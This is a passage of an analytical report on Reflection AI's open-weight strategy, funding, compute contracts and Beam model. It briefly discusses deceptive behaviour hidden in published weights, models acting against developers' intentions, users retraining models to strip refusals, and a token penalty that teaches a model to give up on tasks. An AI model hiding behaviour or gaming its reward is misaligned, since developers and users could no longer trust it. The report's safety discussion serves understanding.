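In its October announcement, Reflection rejected "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works, and called for "rigorous science conducted in the open". The company also promised to invest in evaluation, security research and standards for responsible deployment, but Adhimi's account of the announcement gives no budget for this work.

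The argument for openness is that outsiders can do more with a model's weights than with paid access alone. A researcher with only paid access to a closed model can send it questions and read the answers. With the weights, they can also study the model's internal calculations, retrain it to see what it might be made to do, and keep a fixed version for later comparison. Laskin compared working with a closed model to rocket science in which "you only get to look at the rocket", according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). He was talking about scientific research, but the same point applies to safety testing. Antonoglou made the safety argument to Turing Post, saying that openness lets more people inspect and stress-test a system.

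How much they can learn depends on what else the company publishes. Ai2, a research institute that releases its training data and code along with its models, argues that outsiders need all of these to reproduce results and assess safety claims. Reflection plans to withhold the data and the pipeline, so a tester might find that its model behaves badly in some situation but be unable to trace the cause.

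Laskin's warning about Chinese models shows the same limit. If a state can hide deceptive behaviour in published weights, inspecting weights does not guarantee that a model is safe, whoever made it. But if inspection reliably finds such behaviour, Western companies have less reason to fear a Chinese model.

Critics of open weights object mainly to the loss of control after release. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, close a user's account, correct the model or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of these things, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. *The Open Source AI Question*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast discussion between Nathan Labenz and Robert Wright, also raises the concern that as models grow more sophisticated, they may become more likely to act against their developers' intentions. It suggests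 that layering many safeguards may be the best hope in a world of open models.

Reflection AI's *Research* page places the company in the tradition of the internet and Linux, but the comparison fails when a flaw needs correcting. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because the flaw puts their own computers at risk. A model that can help plan a cyberattack mainly endangers other people, so a user who wants that help has reason to keep the uncorrected version.

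Supporters of open models have two main replies. One is that keeping models closed creates its own danger. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the risk of misuse seriously but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks, whose venture arm has invested in Reflection. His argument gives a reason to accept some risk of misuse, but released models would remain just as hard to control.

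The other reply is that a new release matters only if it adds to the danger from models already available. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* shows how a developer can test this. Before releasing its Inkling models, the company ran its own evaluations, had four independent organisations test the models, and retrained them to find out how dangerous a user could make them. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. These tests are a useful standard for the evaluation work Reflection promised, especially the retraining, which examines what users can do after release.

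Reflection's ambitions make that defence harder to use. In January 2026 Antonoglou said he hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" that year, according to *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026), an interview sponsored by Disruptive, one of the company's investors. Such a model could have dangerous abilities that no earlier open model had, and Reflection would have to find them before release because it could not withdraw the weights afterwards.

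## What was the round taken to signal, and what has happened since?

Some commentators took the October 2025 round as evidence that investors were overpaying for AI teams with little to sell. Others saw it as American money going into a rival to China's open models. Both could be right, since investors can overpay for something their country wants.

### Excess or national project?

Concerns about excess began with the market as a whole. In his report on the round, Biswas noted that venture investors worldwide had put $97 billion into start-ups in the third quarter of 2025, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. About 46 per cent of that, or roughly $45 billion, went to AI firms. He did not say that prices were too high, but in a Bank of America survey that October, 54 per cent of fund managers said AI stocks were in a bubble, against 38 per cent who did not, according to *Is the AI industry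 in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The question was about AI stocks in general, so the answers are weak evidence about Reflection.

Turing Post made the case against Reflection itself in March 2026. It thought the founders "unusually credible" but found no released model, no public pricing and no clear sign of adoption. It argued that Reflection was asking the market to believe that open models could catch closed ones, that reinforcement learning would be decisive, that companies and governments would pay for frontier training, and that a start-up could set products aside while its rivals kept releasing them. By then Anthropic's coding agent alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, about as much as Reflection was trying to raise that month.

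The founders themselves promoted the view that the round was about national competition, and reporters took it up. eWeek presented the round as a challenge to "China's AI Edge". Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that some investors called the company the "DeepSeek of the West". *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Trump administration also hopes Reflection will rival cheap Chinese models.

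The named investors were mostly private firms and did not include the US government, though one list includes Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

### The $25 billion price

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 March 2026 that Reflection was in talks to raise $2.5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion, up from earlier expectations of just over $20 billion (Poddar, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25B in massive funding showdown*). JPMorgan Chase was considering joining the round (Cygnus, 2026, *Reflection AI targets $25 billion valuation as JPMorgan explores investment*). At that price, the new investors would get 9 per cent of the company, and existing shares would be worth about three times what they were after the October round, less than six months earlier.

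Laskin confirmed the price on 23 April, when he told CNBC that the company was raising money at $25 billion pre-money. It is less clear that the round closed:

- Sacra and FutureSearch both treat it as complete and date it to March. Laskin's statement that the company was still raising in late April makes that date doubtful.
- Turing Post lists it under April, marks the amount and JPMorgan's role as lead investor as "reported", and notes that databases disagree about the closing date.
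- Reuters, writing in October, repeated Laskin's April remark and did not mention a completed round.
- Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, wrote that the company "has" a $25 billion valuation, but her source was the same CNBC interview.

FutureSearch says the round got so little coverage that Wikipedia still listed the October 2025 round as the latest. That could be because the round closed quietly or because it never closed. The money may well have arrived later in the spring, but the only evidence is a few trackers that could all be relying on the March and April press reports. The $25 billion is best treated as a price the chief executive confirmed, and the $2.5 billion as unconfirmed.

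The higher price is weak evidence against the charge of excess, because in an overheated market the next investor overpays too. Reflection released no model between October and April, so its asking price tripled without any new public evidence of what it could build, though investors may have seen private results.

### $7.3 billion of rented chips

On 22 June 2026, Reflection announced its contract to rent chips at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. The rent is $150 million a month, which adds up to $6.3 billion by the end of 2029. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026) attributes the monthly figure to Reflection, so it is better sourced than most of the numbers in the company's history.

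Reflection announced the Nebius contract on 14 July and put it at more than $1 billion, according to Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius* (2026). The Next Web reported that Nebius confirmed the contract, which also runs through 2029 and covers the same type of chip. Neither report gives a payment schedule, but $1 billion spread evenly would come to about $24 million a month, bringing the combined monthly bill to about $174 million.

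| Equity raised | Amount | Share of the $7.3 billion | Months of the combined bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced rounds, 2024–25 | $2.13 billion | 29% | 12 |
| With the unconfirmed 2026 round | $4.63 billion | 63% | 27 |

These figures are generous to Reflection. They leave out salaries and everything the company had spent before July.

The SpaceX total is a maximum, however, because the contract has a 90-day exit clause. From October 2026, Reflection was committed to only about $450 million of rent at any time. SpaceX could use the same clause to take back the chips just as quickly, and it has other customers for its computing capacity, including Anthropic and Google.

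Reflection's sales are unlikely to cover the rent on its cluster soon. FutureSearch forecasts annualised revenue of $60 million at the end of 2027, with a range of $5 million to $380 million. The SpaceX contract costs $1.8 billion a year, so even revenue at the top of that range would cover only about a fifth of it. Unless the forecast is badly wrong, Reflection will need more money from investors or a much smaller cluster.

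### Beam

Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026, meeting Laskin's promise of a model that year. At first, only selected users could try it. On 16 October the company released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and modify them commercially (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). It also published its post-training recipes (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

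Beam is a text-only mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in under four weeks with 6,144 GB300 chips, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500, according to Constantin. Reinforcement learning therefore took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pre-training. That fits the founders' original view that the gains would come from reinforcement learning, though they had to build the base model themselves.

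Reflection's main claim for Beam is that it finishes tasks in few tokens. During reinforcement learning, the company penalised the model for unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task".

For example, suppose a model earns 1 point for solving a task and loses 0.01 points for every thousand tokens it uses. An attempt of 30,000 tokens loses 0.3 points, so a model that succeeds one time in five averages −0.1 points and would score better by giving up immediately. If more training raises the success rate to one in two, the average becomes +0.2, and trying scores better than giving up. Antonoglou's solution was extensive reinforcement learning, with more than 100 million attempts in all.

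Reflection's own tests put Beam close to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in July and its successor, GLM-5.3, in August, as Forlini pointed out. The outside result is less flattering:

| Test | Beam | Comparison model | Who reported the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (agent tasks on a command line) | 80.1 | Kimi K3 (China): 88.3 | Reflection |
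| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 80.9 | Inkling (US): 77.6 | Reflection |
| Artificial Analysis index | 30 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (China): 46 | FutureSearch, citing Artificial Analysis |

The independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Beam tenth among open-weight models on its index. Before the launch, Olson (2026) had reported in *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up* that Beam was likely to trail the best American models and compete with the top Chinese ones. The report was right about the American models but too hopeful about the Chinese ones, at least on this index, where Beam was 16 points behind the leader.

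The efficiency claim has held up better. According to Marshall, Artificial Analysis said early signs suggested that Beam was one of the most token-efficient open models it had seen "for its level of intelligence". Reflection says Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with a quarter to a third of the computation, though it describes this as an approximate comparison, not a measured cost.

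A customer's cost for a task is the price per token times the number of tokens used. A model priced at $2 per million tokens that needs 10,000 costs 2 cents, while one priced at $1 per million that needs 30,000 costs 3 cents. Reflection had not set a price for its own service when it released the weights, so buyers could not yet compare Beam's cost per task with that of other models.

Beam also had American competition. Antonoglou had told Turing Post that the lack of a Western base model was a gap "we were the only ones positioned to fill". By the time Reflection filled it, Thinking Machines had released Inkling and Nvidia had its Nemotron models. Meta released Muse Spark Open one day before Beam's weights came out and called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Meta's licence is more restrictive, since companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement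 to sell access to the model. This gives Beam an advantage with some businesses.

Reflection may prefer to be judged on a later model than Beam. The Information, in a story Olson cites, described the start-up as trying to catch up after Nvidia invested in it. According to FutureSearch, The Information also reported that Reflection planned to release a first model in 2026 and a larger one in early 2027. "To build a big rocket ship, it takes time," Laskin told CNBC. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11 per cent chance of having the top-ranked open-weight model at any point before 2028. It reasons that first models from new laboratories almost never lead the rankings, but that the leader changes every month or two and Reflection has an unusual amount of compute.

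### Is there demand for an American open model?

Reflection has signed prominent partners. In May 2026 it agreed to supply models to the Department of Energy, whose Genesis Mission covers 17 national laboratories, and to the Pentagon for use on classified networks. In South Korea it is working with the retail group Shinsegae on a 250-megawatt "sovereign AI factory". Olson describes an AI factory as a product that lets an institution combine Reflection's models with its own data and computing power in a private system. He reported that hedge funds and trading firms were already eager to build such systems.

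These deals show interest, but not yet sales. FutureSearch describes them as "all memoranda, none priced" and warns that government work can add $100 million overnight or come to nothing. The Pentagon also made agreements with other leading laboratories, so it did not pick Reflection over them.

The company's argument gained support in June 2026, when US restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models showed customers that they could lose access to a closed model overnight, as Reuters noted when it reported the Nebius contract. A company that has downloaded a model's weights does not face that risk. In *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) also saw a market among Western companies and governments that can't use Chinese models or don't want to.

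The market for Reflection's part of such systems may be much smaller than headline forecasts for sovereign AI. Turing Post cites a McKinsey estimate of $500 billion to $600 billion by 2030, but expects most of the money to go first to infrastructure, cloud services and deployment. Open-weight models have at times accounted for most usage on platforms that offer many models, but executives and analysts told Olson that their share of corporate use, where customers spend far more, was small.

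In August 2026 the White House also finalised an exemption for American open-weight models from security reviews before release, according to FutureSearch. This supports the view that Washington wants one or more national champions, but it also leaves more of the safety testing to developers. Reflection said on 5 October that Beam was still going through final evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It published the weights 11 days later.

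### Nvidia's talks

On 10 October 2026, between Beam's unveiling and the release of its weights, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it. Constantin compared that report with a separate one from Bloomberg:

| | Financial Times | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | People with direct knowledge of the matter | One person familiar with the matter |
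| Larger investment | Yes | Yes |
| Chips or computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Acqui-hire | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Full purchase | Yes | Not mentioned |
| State of the talks | Early; could fall apart, or produce a deal within weeks | Early; no terms agreed |

The evidence therefore better supports the possibility of more money or chips from Nvidia. The talks had not produced a completed deal when Turing Post updated its profile of the company after the weights came out. Constantin compares the options without giving a price for any of them, so the talks can't yet show whether the $25 billion valuation was reasonable.

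In an acqui-hire, Nvidia would hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company, which could let Nvidia avoid a long competition review. Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip start-up Groq, licensing its technology and hiring its chief executive and chief operating officer. In September The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia had structured that deal to escape antitrust review. A similar deal with Reflection would probably attract attention too.

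An acqui-hire could also be awkward for Reflection's other investors. They would be left with shares in a company that had lost its researchers, so their return would depend largely on the licence fee and how much of it the company paid out.

A full purchase by Nvidia would weaken the founders' argument for openness, which is that customers should not depend on one powerful supplier. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where Reflection published Beam's weights, for $12.93 billion. If it also bought Reflection, Nvidia would own the chip designs, a main channel for distributing open models and one of the few American companies founded to make them. Beam would stay available because its Apache licence is irrevocable, but Nvidia would decide whether to release the next model's weights.
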